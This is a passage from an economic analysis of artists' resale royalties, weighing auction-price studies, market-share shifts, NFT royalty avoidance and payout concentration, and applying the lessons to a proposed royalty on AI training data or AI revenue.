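Some laws allow waivers only in certain cases. California let artists give up the statutory percentage only in exchange for a higher one. A separate European Union rule lets authors take back rights their publisher isn't using. Copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg's *Bill Cornish Memorial Lecture* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2023) explains that member states may let authors waive this right only if a collective bargaining agreement covers them. The lecture also describes how the stronger party can get around such protections by insisting that the law of a less protective country govern the contract. Unlike an auction in London, a licence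 to train a model has no obvious location, so it could name the law of almost any country.

### Half a million auction sales

The best-known test of the price argument is Banternghansa and Graddy's *The impact of the Droit de Suite in the UK* (2011). The published article covers 1993 to 2007. The 2009 working paper and the slides that Farchy and Graddy prepared for WIPO both cover 1996 to 2007, and the figures that follow are from the slides.

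Banternghansa and Graddy studied 572,118 works sold at auction for more than €1,000 in five separate twelve-month periods. About 53,000 qualified for the British royalty, or would have if sold in Britain. The researchers used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a group affected by a law with the change in a similar group that was not. They compared eligible works with other works in Britain, then compared that gap with the same gap in countries whose law had not changed. To measure prices, they built one index that adjusts for the features of each work and another that tracks works sold more than once.

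| Place of sale | Eligible works, price growth per year | Other works | Gap (points) | British gap minus this gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 7.7% | 5.5% | 2.2 | – |
| United States | 4.2% | 5.2% | −1.0 | 3.1 |
| France | 3.4% | 3.5% | −0.1 | 2.2 |
| Germany | 1.7% | 1.6% | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Switzerland | 0.9% | 1.2% | −0.3 | 2.4 |
| Other countries | 6.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 | 0.1 |

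(Some differences don't match exactly because of rounding.) If the royalty had pushed British prices down, the last column should contain negative numbers, and it has none. The differences from the United States, France and Germany are statistically significant. Since nobody thinks that a royalty makes paintings more expensive, demand for living artists was probably growing unusually fast in London, which could hide a small fall caused by the royalty.

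The timing could also make a fall in prices harder to detect. Britain introduced the royalty in February 2006, and only the last of the five periods, from August 2006 to July 2007, follows that date. Farchy and Graddy say that, in theory, prices should fall as soon as buyers firmly expect the law. The European Union adopted its directive in September 2001, so part of any fall could have happened years before the last comparison.

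The numbers of works sold are less reassuring than the prices. Between 2004–05 and 2006–07, sales of eligible works rose by 32% in both Britain (from 2,773 to 3,653) and the United States, while sales of other works rose by 21% in Britain and 11% in the United States. By the study's own method, eligible works in Britain therefore fell behind by about 11 percentage points compared with the United States. They fell behind by more than 30 points compared with France, where sales of eligible works rose by 49% and sales of other works by 7%.

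This is weak evidence of harm, because sales of eligible works grew equally fast in London and in America. The difference between the two markets comes entirely from works the royalty didn't cover. Over the whole period from 1996, sales of eligible works grew by 146% in Britain and 123% in the United States, but much of that growth came before the law.

*The impact of the resale right on the British art market* (Capelle-Blancard, Farchy and Moureau, 2016) also found no harm to the British market, using expensive works sold between 2002 and 2014. *Droit de Suite* (Zeitoune, 2017), a smaller study of postwar and contemporary paintings sold by Christie's, found a possible negative effect on cheaper works and none on the most expensive ones. This would fit a royalty that takes 4% of the price of a cheap painting and almost none of the price of a very expensive one.

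CISAC's *WIPO conference on resale right sees overwhelming support for international action* reported the null results under a heading that the right "has no impact on art work prices". The studies support only the weaker claim that nobody has reliably detected an impact.

### Four Scottish painters

Chavale reached the opposite result with a much narrower comparison. The Scottish Colourists were four painters (Peploe, Hunter, Cadell and Fergusson) whose works collectors often buy as a group. When Britain extended the royalty to heirs in 2012, only Fergusson had died recently enough to qualify, in 1961. Chavale collected the prices of 758 of their oil paintings sold at British auctions from 2003 to 2021.

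| | Before 2012 | From 2012 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fergusson | €67,607 (50 paintings) | €61,355 (72) | −€6,252 |
| The other three | €88,263 (289) | €114,905 (347) | +€26,642 |

Fergusson's average price fell by 9%, while the other artists' average rose by 30%. The difference between the two changes is €32,893, which Chavale attributes to the royalty. The standard error, a measure of how much chance could move the estimate, is €17,762, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about €67,700 to a rise of about €1,900. Adjusting for the size of the paintings gives a fall of €32,244, with a slightly smaller standard error. Adjusting for each artist's general price level as well reduces the estimated fall to €28,056.

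The estimated fall is far too large for the royalty to explain. On a painting that sells for €61,355, the royalty is about €2,341, and the estimated fall is 14 times that. Buyers might also allow for royalties on later sales, but these would add too little to explain the difference. Even if buyers expected another royalty every ten years forever, at the same price, all the payments would be worth about €4,800 today at a 7% discount rate. In fact, the resale right in Fergusson's work ends in 2031.

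A more likely explanation is that collectors' tastes changed. Because Fergusson was the only artist subject to the royalty, a change in his reputation after 2012 would look the same in the data as an effect of the law, and so would weaker works coming up for sale. The standard error doesn't capture this problem because it treats the 122 Fergussons as independent, although a change in his reputation would affect all of them.

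Chavale tried to rule out such explanations by pretending that the law had started in 2007 or 2017. The estimated effects were a fall of €4,684 and a rise of €4,249, neither statistically significant. But their standard errors were above €21,000, so these tests could easily have missed a fall as large as the one Chavale found for 2012. Chavale calls the result a "proof-of-concept" and recommends repeating the method with more artists.

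### Effects too small to detect

Neither study contradicts the prediction that artists lose a little at first sale. The formula predicted a fall of 1.6%, which is hard to detect because a painting's price at auction can vary by much more than that depending on who attends. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of €2,341, a study needs a standard error of about €840, and Chavale's was 21 times that. Because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, reaching €840 would take about 340,000 paintings, more than the four Colourists painted.

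The royalty is also small compared with the other costs of buying at auction. For most of the period Chavale studied, auction houses charged buyers a premium of 25% on top of the winning bid, plus 20% value added tax on the premium. On a winning bid of €10,000, the buyer pays a premium of €2,500, tax of €500 and a royalty of €400, so the royalty is 3% of the total. By 2024, the premium on a painting at this price was 25% at Sotheby's, 26% at Christie's and 27.5% at Bonhams, so the choice of auction house could change the buyer's cost by €250 before tax, more than half the royalty.

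The null results are therefore weak evidence about a royalty that takes a large share of AI revenue. An art buyer may owe one royalty in ten years or never, whereas an AI company would owe it on every payment it receives. At a high rate, the royalty could take most of the company's profit unless the company raised its prices or cut its costs. Either change would be much easier to detect than an effect of the resale right on the art market. CISAC's *Artist's Resale Right (ARR)* (2026) lists the lack of harm to the art market among the right's advantages, but this does not support charging AI companies a higher rate.

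### Data licences and scraped works

Rushton (2014) points out in *Droit de suite* that artists in any field can earn money upfront, through later royalties, or both. A publisher that licenses its archive to an AI developer has the same options. Suppose the developer would pay €1 million upfront without royalties, and a new law then entitles the publisher to royalties that both sides expect to be worth €200,000. If developers compete for the archive, the upfront fee should fall to about €800,000, leaving the publisher with uncertain royalties in place of a guaranteed €200,000.

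This exchange may suit a publisher better than a painter. A large publisher can often bear more risk than a young AI company, which may prefer to pay later, out of revenue. A freelance photographer with rent due is, like the painter, poorly placed to bear that risk. The photographer might also have to accept a waiver hidden in a website's terms of service. The case for banning waivers therefore looks stronger for training data than for art, which has thousands of possible buyers.

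The calculation changes if the law charges the developer a percentage of all its revenue and puts the money in a pool. A collector can avoid the resale royalty on a painting by not buying it, but a developer would owe the pool almost the same amount with or without any one archive. Suppose a developer with revenue of €1 billion owes 1%, and licensing an archive would add €20 million to that revenue. The licence would raise the royalty bill by €200,000, so the most the developer would pay upfront falls by the same amount. But if the distribution rule gives the archive 5% of the pool, its owner receives about €500,000. For the painter, the payment and the fall in the price were equal. Here the payment is about €300,000 larger than the fall in the fee, and someone other than the archive's owner pays the difference.

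If the royalty replaced the right to refuse training, upfront fees for material that developers could already access might disappear, because publishers would have no permission left to sell. Publishers could still charge for access to private archives or for clean, regularly updated files.

A later royalty would be a clear gain for people whose work developers scraped from the web without payment, because there was no first price to lower. Rub describes the same effect in resale laws that cover works already sold. Under these laws, established artists receive a windfall while the present owners bear a cost they couldn't have foreseen when they bought, which Rub considers grossly unfair to the owners. Developers who took works without asking have a weaker claim to sympathy than a collector who paid the full price. But they might not bear the whole cost, since they could pass some of it on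 to their customers through higher prices, and some to the publishers and photographers who sign new licences, through lower fees.

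## Whether business moves to places without the royalty

People who can't pass a royalty on can try to avoid it by trading in a country that doesn't charge it. The art trade predicted that the resale right would drive sales abroad in this way. Ed Dolman, then chief executive of Christie's, warned that clients "will go where they can to get the best deal" (Adam 2005, *Droit de suite is pushing art sales away from Europe*).

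### When moving a painting pays

The owner of a painting in London gains by selling it in New York if

royalty saved > transport and insurance + extra taxes and fees + loss from weaker bidding

This holds even when the auction house bills the buyer for the royalty, because bidders then offer less. The table assumes that moving a painting costs €1,500 plus 0.5% of its price (invented figures) and that bidders in both cities would pay the same.

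| Price | Royalty saved | Cost of moving | Gain from moving | Gain if the royalty were a flat 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €10,000 | €400 | €1,550 | −€1,150 | −€1,150 |
| €50,000 | €2,000 | €1,750 | €250 | €250 |
| €350,000 | €8,000 | €3,250 | €4,750 | €10,750 |
| €2,000,000 | €12,500 | €11,500 | €1,000 | €68,500 |
| €10,000,000 | €12,500 | €51,500 | −€39,000 | €348,500 |

Moving a cheap painting costs more than the royalty. So does moving a very expensive one, because insurance keeps rising with the price after the royalty has reached its €12,500 cap. On these assumptions, owners gain most by moving paintings priced between €350,000 and €500,000. Even at €350,000, the owner would lose by moving the painting if New York bidders paid 1.4% less. Without the taper and the cap, the owner of the €10 million painting would have a strong reason to move it.

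In 2001, before the cap existed, UNICEF sold René Gaffé's art collection in New York. *A study into the likely impact of the implementation of the Resale Right* (Graddy and Szymanski, 2005) cites several accounts that the royalty was one reason UNICEF chose New York over Paris.

Graddy and Szymanski wrote their study for the UK Patent Office just before Britain introduced the royalty. They expected some of the most expensive sales to move abroad, but doubted that a dealer with loyal customers in Manchester would sell a €3,000 work in New York to save €120. They were most concerned about works that came to London from outside the EU, since an owner in Tokyo has to ship a painting somewhere anyway. Such works made up 29% of the lots in Christie's modern and contemporary auctions in London between 1982 and 1994. But these imports already faced a larger charge. Britain introduced import VAT on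 art at 2.5% in 1995 and raised it to 5% in 1999, and Graddy and Szymanski found little evidence that it had dramatically harmed the London market. At 5%, the tax on a €2 million painting is €100,000, eight times the maximum royalty.

The people Chavale interviewed in 2019 made similar calculations. A specialist at Sotheby's said that transport and customs charges would almost outweigh the saving, and an art consultant said that the cap made moving a sale pointless. The exception was White Cube, a gallery that sells in several countries. Its representative said that many clients and sales staff try to move sales to avoid the royalty, sometimes even when paying it would be cheaper than shipping the work. If the buyer lives in Switzerland, the gallery can make the sale there.

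### London after 2006 and 2012

In *The impact of the resale right on the British art market*, Capelle-Blancard, Farchy and Moureau tested directly whether the royalty drove art sales out of Britain. They listed the 500 artists with the highest auction turnover in each year from 2002 to 2014, 1,193 artists in all. For each artist they recorded the most expensive and the cheapest auction sale of the year, about 9,800 sales in total. They compared Britain with the United States, which has no national royalty, and with France, which had one throughout. Farchy and Graddy report the detailed figures.

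| Change in average yearly sales by value | UK | US | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living artists, before and after 2006 | +871% | +359% | – |
| All works, before and after 2006 | +238% | +141% | – |
| Artists dead less than 70 years, before and after 2012 | +80% | +156% | −11% |
| All works, before and after 2012 | +86% | +107% | – |

There is no sign that sales of living artists' work left Britain after 2006. Their value more than doubled relative to American sales, and their number also grew faster than in America (784% against 477%). As with Banternghansa and Graddy's price figures, strong demand in London could have hidden a small loss of sales.

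The extension of the royalty to artists' heirs in 2012 is harder to interpret. After the change, annual sales of the newly covered artists' work were 1.8 times their typical earlier level in Britain and 2.56 times in the United States. British sales therefore fell by 30% relative to American ones. For all works, the relative fall was only 10%, so sales of the newly covered artists' work did worse than the British market as a whole.

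Farchy and Graddy reply that France's law didn't change either, yet France did worse than Britain. They correctly conclude that the figures don't establish an effect of the royalty, but the figures don't rule one out either. British sales doubled relative to France's and fell by 30% relative to those of the other country whose law didn't change.

Neither country is an ideal comparison. A seller leaving London would probably go to New York, so a sale that moved would count as both a British loss and an American gain, and the gap would overstate how much business left Britain. France is a better test of movement within Europe. Before 2012, someone selling a Picasso owed the royalty in Paris but not in London, and the reform removed London's advantage. If the royalty strongly influenced where people sold, London's sales should have fallen relative to Paris's, but they rose.

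The royalty also looks too small to explain a 30% fall. In 2024 it came to 1.75% of the value of British auction sales of post-war and contemporary art, according to CISAC. A boom in New York for a few very expensive artists is a more likely cause. But the study could easily have missed a smaller loss, such as 5%. The researchers recorded only each artist's most expensive and cheapest sales, so they may have left out many of the mid-priced works that owners had most reason to move.

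### Europe's falling market share

Using auction data from 2002 to 2018, Ginsburgh and McAndrew (2020) conclude in *Artists' resale rights* that the royalty has "potentially been a factor" in the decline of the EU's share of world sales. They also find that a uniform royalty didn't redistribute sales among EU countries, although the directive's drafters had wanted to stop differences in national law from distorting trade.

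Ginsburgh and McAndrew had both taken part in the debate for years. Ginsburgh had published arguments against the right in 2005, and both had worked on a report that year for the organisers of the Maastricht art fair. McAndrew's firm, Arts Economics, compiles the art trade's best-known annual market report. The British Art Market Federation, which lobbies for the trade, commissioned a 2011 report in which McAndrew found that sales of European works had risen in the United States and fallen in Britain. On the other side, Farchy and Graddy summarised for WIPO a 2016 study that Farchy had co-written. Graddy, who had predicted some diversion in 2005 and then failed to find it, is the most reassuring case.

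A country's market share can fall for reasons unrelated to a royalty. The European Commission's *Report on the Implementation and Effect of the Resale Right Directive* (2011), using data from Arts Economics, shows that Britain's share of world auction sales of living artists' work fell from 27% to 20% between 2005 and 2010. Its share for artists who had died within the previous 70 years also fell from 27% to 20%, although Britain didn't yet charge a royalty on their work.

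The United States has no royalty, yet its share of living artists' sales fell further, from 54% to 37%, while China's rose from 8% to 24%. The value of sales of living artists' work grew by 92% in the EU and 60% in the United States. The Commission found "no clear patterns" linking Europe's lost share to the royalty.

Whether Britain appears to have lost business after introducing the royalty depends on the starting year. Its share of world auction sales of work by living EU artists fell from 62% in 2008 to 42% in 2010, but it had been 40% in 2002, four years before the royalty. Auction houses also told the Commission that clients had moved sales to New York and had named the royalty as one of the costs they considered. Some sales probably did move, but too few to distinguish from the art market's ordinary fluctuations.

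The art trade has offered weak evidence that royalties drive sales elsewhere. In 2005 David Kusin, whose firm wrote the report for the Maastricht fair, told Adam that art sales were already moving from Europe to the United States on a dramatic scale. But the report covers 2003, when Britain had no royalty and accounted for more than half of the EU's art sales. The British Art Market Federation later blamed royalties for part of a 3% fall in Britain's market share in 2013. Critics quoted by The Art Newspaper replied that the federation's figures covered only auctions, about half the market.

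Shaw found that the trade had largely accepted the royalty by 2026, though the federation's chairman, Tom Christopherson, complained of an administrative cost that New York and Hong Kong don't have. In The Art Newspaper (2024), the federation had argued that Britain could keep its market share only if trading there was as cheap and simple as in rival centres. Britain still had 18% of world art sales in 2025, behind America's 44% and ahead of China's 14%, according to Art Basel and UBS (2026). China had briefly ranked first in 2011, and it had no royalty during its market's rise or its fall.

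### Royalties that sellers could switch off

The trade in NFTs shows what can happen when business can move very easily. An NFT (non-fungible token) is a unique entry on a blockchain, which is a shared public ledger. The entry records who owns a digital item such as an image. Many creators set a royalty on resales, and the large marketplaces deducted it automatically. A creator who set a 10% royalty received $100 from a $1,000 resale, without a collecting society or an invoice.

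For a while this worked on a scale that visual artists had never seen, generating $1.5 billion in royalties between August 2021 and May 2022 (Fortune, 2023). Then monthly sales fell from $4.7 billion in January 2022 to $700 million in August, according to Forkast's *NFT marketplaces ditching standard royalty fees labeled “short-sighted”*, and marketplaces began to compete for the remaining traders. Magic Eden, the largest marketplace on the Solana blockchain, made royalties optional. A new marketplace, Blur, opened in October 2022 with reduced royalties, and by August 2023 it handled more than 70% of daily trading on Ethereum, the main blockchain for NFTs. Its success put pressure on the previous leader, OpenSea, to cut royalties too. Most of the marketplaces that gave up compulsory royalties kept their own fees, according to Blockworks' *Greed killed NFT royalties. The marketplaces that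 dropped them could be next*.

The share of sales that avoid the royalty measures this competition better than creators' falling income does. Sales had already dropped by 85% before Blur opened, so royalties would have fallen by about as much at an unchanged rate. *Intellectual Property Rights and Entrepreneurship in the NFT Ecosystem* (2025) reports that 50–60% of resales avoid the royalty on platforms that don't comply. If those sales are typical in price, a nominal 10% royalty on such a platform yields an effective rate of 4–5%. The implied loss is a rough estimate, but it is far larger than any that researchers have found in the art market.

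Automatic payment failed because the royalty was part of the marketplace's software and not of the token. *SACRÉ BLEU* (2024), a technical proposal for enforcing NFT royalties, explains that ERC-721, the standard for NFTs on Ethereum, does not distinguish sales from other transfers. A token's program records who owns the token and lets the owner authorise someone else, such as a marketplace, to transfer it. It handles a $1 million sale in the same way as a gift or a move between two accounts with the same owner. Only the marketplace has the price needed to calculate the royalty, and a rival can attract sellers by leaving the royalty out.

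Some traders avoided marketplaces even before royalties became optional. *Understanding Security Issues in the NFT Ecosystem* (2021) found 56,920 cases on the blockchain in which a token listed on OpenSea changed hands elsewhere and the buyer paid the seller directly within 15 minutes of the transfer. Some of these traders may have wanted to avoid OpenSea's fee more than the royalty. The count is probably too low, because it leaves out payments in ordinary money. In about 9% of the collections on OpenSea, creators raised the royalty after the first sale, which gave owners a reason to resent it.

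A London auction house can't compete by dropping the royalty, because the law requires it whichever house makes the sale. An owner can't avoid it by switching from Christie's to Sotheby's and would have to sell the painting abroad. NFT sellers only had to switch to another website, where they could reach many of the same buyers, and there was no cap on the royalties they saved.

### What could move in AI

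Like White Cube, and unlike a collector with one painting, an AI company can divide its business among countries. It can train a model in one, keep its head office in another and sell to customers in a third. How easily it could escape a royalty depends on which of these activities the royalty applies to.

| What moves | Charge on training in the country | Charge on sales to users in the country |
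|---|---|---|
| The training run | Escapes | Still pays |
| The head office | Still pays if training stays | Still pays if the law covers foreign sellers |
| The customer's billing address | No effect | May escape |
| Published weights, which customers run themselves | Escape if the developer trained the model abroad | Escape |
| A model trained on another model's outputs | Pays only on its own training | Still pays |

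A charge on training would be the easiest to avoid. Suppose a country charges developers 5% of what they spend on training there, so a developer owes €25 million on a €500 million training run. If equivalent computing costs 2% more abroad, the developer pays an extra €10 million to move and saves €15 million overall. Customers would receive the same model over the internet, so the developer would not lose revenue by moving, as an art seller might if bidding were weaker in New York. The saving grows with the size of the run, so the largest developers would be the most likely to leave.

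AI companies facing a royalty could train their models in another country. Japan amended its Copyright Act in 2018 to allow the copying of works for data analysis, including commercial AI training, unless it would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Singapore's Copyright Act of 2021 allows anyone with lawful access to works to copy them for computational analysis, and contracts can't take that permission away. Neither law requires payment. A country that charged for training while others allowed it free might collect little and lose data centres as well.

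These exceptions would give much less protection against a charge on sales. A developer that trained lawfully in Tokyo could still owe a royalty on subscriptions sold in Paris if French law attached the royalty to the sale. Governments already tax digital services this way. Since 2003, foreign companies have had to charge VAT on digital services they sell to consumers in the EU, wherever they keep their servers.

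A developer would usually lose more by withdrawing from a country than by paying the royalty. Suppose it earns €100 million a year from French users and spends €60 million on serving them. It has already paid for training, so leaving France wouldn't save that cost. A royalty of 1% of revenue would take €1 million, while withdrawal would give up €40 million. On these figures, the royalty would have to exceed 40% before leaving made financial sense. Withdrawal is a greater risk in small countries, where the cost of complying could exceed the profit. A developer that earns €400,000 there after serving costs would leave if reporting and legal advice cost €500,000.

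Some customers could move their purchases abroad on paper. A multinational might buy its subscriptions through an American subsidiary and let employees in Germany use them. The law could base the royalty on where the users are instead of where the invoice goes, but someone would have to count the users. This resembles the NFT problem, because the royalty depends on information held by a company that would rather not pay it.

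Companies can also avoid a royalty on sales by downloading a model with open weights and running it themselves. A low royalty would rarely be their reason for doing so. At a rate of 1%, a company that spends €1 million a year on access to a model would save only €10,000, far less than the cost of running its own servers. But if more companies ran their own models for other reasons, such as privacy, the sales subject to the royalty would still shrink.

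Distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's output, breaks the connection between the contributors' works and the model that earns the money, because the smaller model's developer may never have copied the novels and photographs the larger one learned from. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published six smaller models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with its large model R1. It built them from open-weight models by Meta and Alibaba, so each depended on training data that at least two companies had collected.

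Suppose a developer buys €1 million worth of answers from a large model and uses them to build a product that earns €100 million a year from local users. A 1% royalty on only the sale of the answers would bring contributors €10,000, while one on everything local users pay for AI services would bring them about €1 million a year from this product. To collect the larger sum, the law would have to base the royalty on the product sold, because the developer could truthfully say that it had copied none of the contributors' works. The law would also have to bind every company that sells to the same users. If foreign developers who build products this way were exempt, customers could avoid the royalty as easily as NFT traders did, by choosing another website.

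## Who gets paid and how much

Resale royalties depend on auction prices, which are extremely unequal. In 2016, 1.15% of the works by living artists sold at auction brought in 72% of the money, according to Farchy and Graddy.

### France and its neighbours

The French collecting society ADAGP paid out €5.9 million in royalties on auction sales in 2014, to 3,246 people.

| | People paid | Artists whose work sold | Total | Average per person | Average per artist |
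|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living artists | 1,024 | 1,024 | €2.1 million | €2,100 | €2,100 |
| Heirs | 2,222 | 814 | €3.8 million | €1,700 | €4,700 |
| All | 3,246 | 1,838 | €5.9 million | €1,800 | €3,200 |

The typical dead artist's work earned more than twice as much as a living artist's, but nearly three heirs shared the money, so each heir received slightly less than a living artist did.

Most artists earned far less than these averages. Farchy and Graddy report that 70% received under €1,000 and 5% received €15,000 or more. They also report that the average, excluding the top and bottom 5% of artists, was between €1,800 and €1,950 in the years from 2012 to 2015. We can use this to estimate what the top 5% received. At about €1,875 each, the middle 90% (some 1,650 artists) would have received €3.1 million. The bottom 5% received almost nothing, so about €2.8 million, or 47% of the total,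 went to the top 92 artists, at around €30,000 each.

The true concentration is probably higher, because ADAGP doesn't represent Picasso or Matisse. Their heirs manage the rights themselves.

For some artists, one royalty can exceed what they earned from the first sale. The painter Sam Szafran told ADAGP that a painting he had sold for 800 francs, or about €120, had just been resold in Versailles for €166,000. The European scale gives a royalty of €5,480 on that price, about 46 times what he was first paid (ignoring inflation).

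The European Commission collected figures from ten countries for 2010, when 6,631 artists and heirs shared about €14 million. Nearly half of that came from France. Denmark had almost as many recipients as France (1,894 against 2,054) but paid out only an eighth as much, so the average was about €450 in Denmark and €3,300 in France. The minimum sale price for a royalty can be as low as €15, which brings in more artists but can't bring in much money.

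### Britain and the figure of 60,000

In 2007, when Britain's royalty covered only living artists, the median payment was £256 and about 80% of the money was owed to the top 100 artists. The Intellectual Property Office, the government body responsible for copyright, took these estimates from a study of auction sales it had commissioned. The office also reports average royalties of £128 "per work" in the cheapest price band and £13,410 for works above €200,000. These can't be averages per work, because a work sold for €3,000 earns only €120 and no work can earn more than €12,500. They may be averages per artist.

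Extending the resale right to artists' heirs in 2012 roughly tripled both the payments and the number of recipients. The collecting society DACS paid £3.0 million to 708 artists in 2011 and £9.5 million to 2,177 artists or their heirs in 2013, before deducting its costs, according to *Artist's Resale Right*, a survey that the Intellectual Property Office published in 2014.

Shaw reports that by February 2026, DACS had paid £144 million to 6,997 artists and heirs since the royalty began, including £9.2 million in 2025. That is an average of about £20,600 each over as much as 20 years. Shaw adds that 60% of payments are under £500 and infers that these come from works priced between £1,000 and £5,000. But a £5,000 work earns only £200, so payments under £500 can come from works priced at anything below £12,500.

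The same article describes the painter Peter Doig as one of an estimated 60,000 visual artists in Britain who benefit from the royalty. The number of artists paid is below 7,000, even with heirs and foreign artists included, so the estimate can't be a count of artists paid. Only 663 of the 2,177 artists whom DACS paid in 2013 were British. Britain's other collecting society, ACS, paid 372 British artists in the year to May 2014, far too few to make up the difference.

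The 60,000 is more likely the number of artists who might one day qualify. DACS had about 50,000 artists in its database in 2008, and Farchy and Graddy note that only about 2% of them would have had a resale by then. That is roughly 1,000 artists, close to the 945 the Commission counted as receiving British royalties in 2007.

### Australia and its Indigenous artists

Australia has charged a flat 5% on resales of A$1,000 or more since June 2010, with no cap. In March 2025, the Australian Government put total royalties at more than A$16 million. When the total stood at A$15 million, the Office for the Arts' *Resale royalties scheme hits $15 million milestone* reported almost 3,000 artists and 33,000 resales.

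Supporters often cite the scheme's benefits for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander artists, some of whom sold early works for very little. Indigenous artists make up 65% of the artists paid and have received 40% of the money, according to Copyright Agency's *The Resale Royalty Scheme will see international royalties flow to Australian artists* (2024). By then, the scheme had paid A$14 million to 2,700 artists, an average of about A$3,200 per Indigenous artist and A$8,900 per non-Indigenous artist. Eighteen of the 50 highest earners were Indigenous.

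Their share of the money was larger in October 2013, at 49%, when they also made up 65% of artists (Department of Communications and the Arts, *Post-Implementation Review*, 2019). This is probably because the Australian law exempts any work whose seller already owned it when the scheme began. Wholesalers of Indigenous art buy paintings outright and resell them quickly, so 37% of their sales qualified by 2013, compared with 2% of auction house sales. Expensive paintings by other artists have been entering the scheme more slowly, as collectors who bought after 2010 decide to sell.

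### Many small payments, little money

The Australian review lists every royalty up to October 2013 by size, which shows how differently payments and money can be distributed.

| Size of royalty | Number | Share of royalties | Total | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A$50 to A$100 | 3,629 | 46.0% | A$271,832 | 13.5% |
| A$101 to A$200 | 2,539 | 32.2% | A$362,138 | 18.0% |
| A$201 to A$500 | 1,350 | 17.1% | A$408,916 | 20.4% |
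| A$501 to A$10,000 | 347 | 4.4% | A$440,252 | 21.9% |
| Over A$10,000 | 21 | 0.3% | A$525,250 | 26.2% |

Ninety-five percent of these royalties were A$500 or less, and 21 sales produced more than a quarter of the money.

Britain's figures are more lopsided. In 2013, DACS paid 710 artists, a third of all those it paid that year, for works priced between €1,000 and €3,000, but these payments came to £151,160, or 1.6% of the total. At ACS, 72% of the British artists paid in the year to May 2014 had at least one sale in this price band, but the band accounted for only 4.7% of what the society paid out.

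DACS's *Ten Years of the Artist's Resale Right* (2016) argues that the royalty helps emerging artists, because 56% of the artists and estates paid in 2015 received less than £500 in total. DACS paid out more than £10 million that year to just over 1,500 recipients. About 840 of them therefore shared at most £420,000, or 4% of the money, while the other 660 averaged at least £14,500.

A low price does not always mean the artist is emerging, since a famous painter may also sell cheap prints. DACS says that more than half of the artists selling in the lowest band sell only in that band. Its figures for British artists show this in 2011 and 2012, but in 2013 only 82 of 469 sold nothing above €3,000.

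Critics sometimes overstate their case too. Ginsburgh and McAndrew find that more than 95% of royalties go to the top 50 artists in each country they analysed, and call the right "severely anti-redistributive". If France was one of those countries, ADAGP's figures for 2014 contradict this finding. The artists ranked 51st to 92nd received at least €15,000 each, or at least €630,000 together. Another 460 or so received at least €1,000 each. Artists outside the top 50 therefore received at least €1.09 million, or 18% of the total, and more than half according to the estimate based on Farchy and Graddy's averages.

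Picasso and Matisse can't explain the gap. For €1.09 million to be only 5% of French royalties, the total would have to be €22 million, nearly four times what ADAGP paid out on auction sales. A more plausible explanation is that Ginsburgh and McAndrew worked from auction records, which may miss many low-priced sales. Their general point still holds with a lower figure, because royalties are very concentrated when 5% of the artists receive 47% of the money.

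In *Resale Royalties Would Hurt Emerging Artists*, Sprigman and Rub (2018) estimated who would have gained from a proposed American resale royalty bill. They applied its terms to 683 sales at Sotheby's and Christie's in March and April 2018. The royalties would have totaled about $2.3 million, of which the Andy Warhol Foundation would have received $308,369, or 13%. Artists under 50 would together have received $52,906, or 2.3%, and no living artist in their twenties would have received anything.

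Sales at these two houses exaggerate the concentration because the houses sell unusually expensive work. The average price in the sample was about $83,000, compared with A$4,500 for a qualifying resale in Australia. But the bill covered only auctions, so younger artists would have received no royalties from the cheaper gallery sales that might have helped them.

Whether this concentration is unfair depends on what the royalty is for. Farchy and Graddy say that lawmakers never designed it as social support for artists in general. Like any author's royalty, it rewards success, and nobody considers book royalties a failure just because bestselling novelists earn most of them. This is a good answer to the complaint that the money goes to famous artists, but not to the complaint that unknown artists pay for it through lower prices when their work is first sold. That loss is probably tiny for most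 of them, though.

### Heirs and living artists

Heirs receive most of the money where royalties have long covered them. Between 2006 and 2010, living artists received 41% of the royalties in Belgium, Denmark, France and Slovakia by number, but only 22% by value. In Sprigman and Rub's simulation, estates receive 57%. But in the first years of Australia's scheme, living artists received 74% of the money, probably because few expensive works by dead artists had changed hands since it began.

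Supporters reply that estates do useful work. The royalty provides a third of the income of the Alfred Munnings estate, which has a museum near Colchester, and the daughters of the painter Patrick Heron told Shaw that his estate depends on it entirely. In a 2014 DACS survey, 32% of estates said they spent royalties on cataloguing and 25% on promoting the artist. Among living artists, 81% said they spent them on living expenses and 73% on materials. Cataloguing a dead painter's work has some public value, but the survey doesn't show how much heirs spent on it, and the law doesn't require them to spend anything.

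A training data royalty that lasted as long as copyright would also pay heirs, though probably a smaller share. Most web pages are less than 30 years old and most of their authors are alive. Heirs would matter more for novels and photographs from the twentieth century.

### What the taper and the cap change

In Europe, the royalty rate falls as the sale price rises, and the royalty on each sale is capped at €12,500. Both rules limit the largest payments, and the royalties of two of the 20 highest-earning artists at French auctions in 2016 show the size of the effect.

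| | Works sold | Total sales | Royalty | Royalty at a flat 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artist ranked 11th | 199 | €2,288,267 | €90,189 | €91,531 |
| Artist ranked 19th | 13 | €15,354,979 | €74,949 | €614,199 |

The artist ranked 19th sold almost seven times as much but received less in royalties, because the sales came from a few very expensive works. At a flat 4% royalty, this artist would have ranked second. Selling many mid-priced works is the best way to earn royalties under the European scale.

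Applying the European scale to the Australian sales, with dollars in place of euros, would have reduced the 21 largest royalties from a total of A$525,250 to an estimated A$175,000. Their share of all royalties would have fallen from 26% to 13%.

Europe's tapered rates wouldn't have helped the artists with cheaper works. Their royalties would have fallen by a fifth, because Europe's top rate is usually 4% rather than 5%. A taper makes payments more equal by reducing the royalties on expensive paintings, but the sellers keep the difference, so none of it reaches struggling artists.

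A cap would work differently in a training data royalty, where the pool is fixed before anyone divides it. Any money above one contributor's cap would be available to the others.

### Dividing 1% of AI revenue

OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $100 billion in annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) by July 2026, according to the writer Benjamin Todd in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). A 1% royalty on that revenue would raise about $1 billion a year, about 80 times what DACS paid out in 2025.

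That pool would have to cover far more works. If 100 million works shared it equally, each would earn $10 a year, or $1 if there were a billion works.

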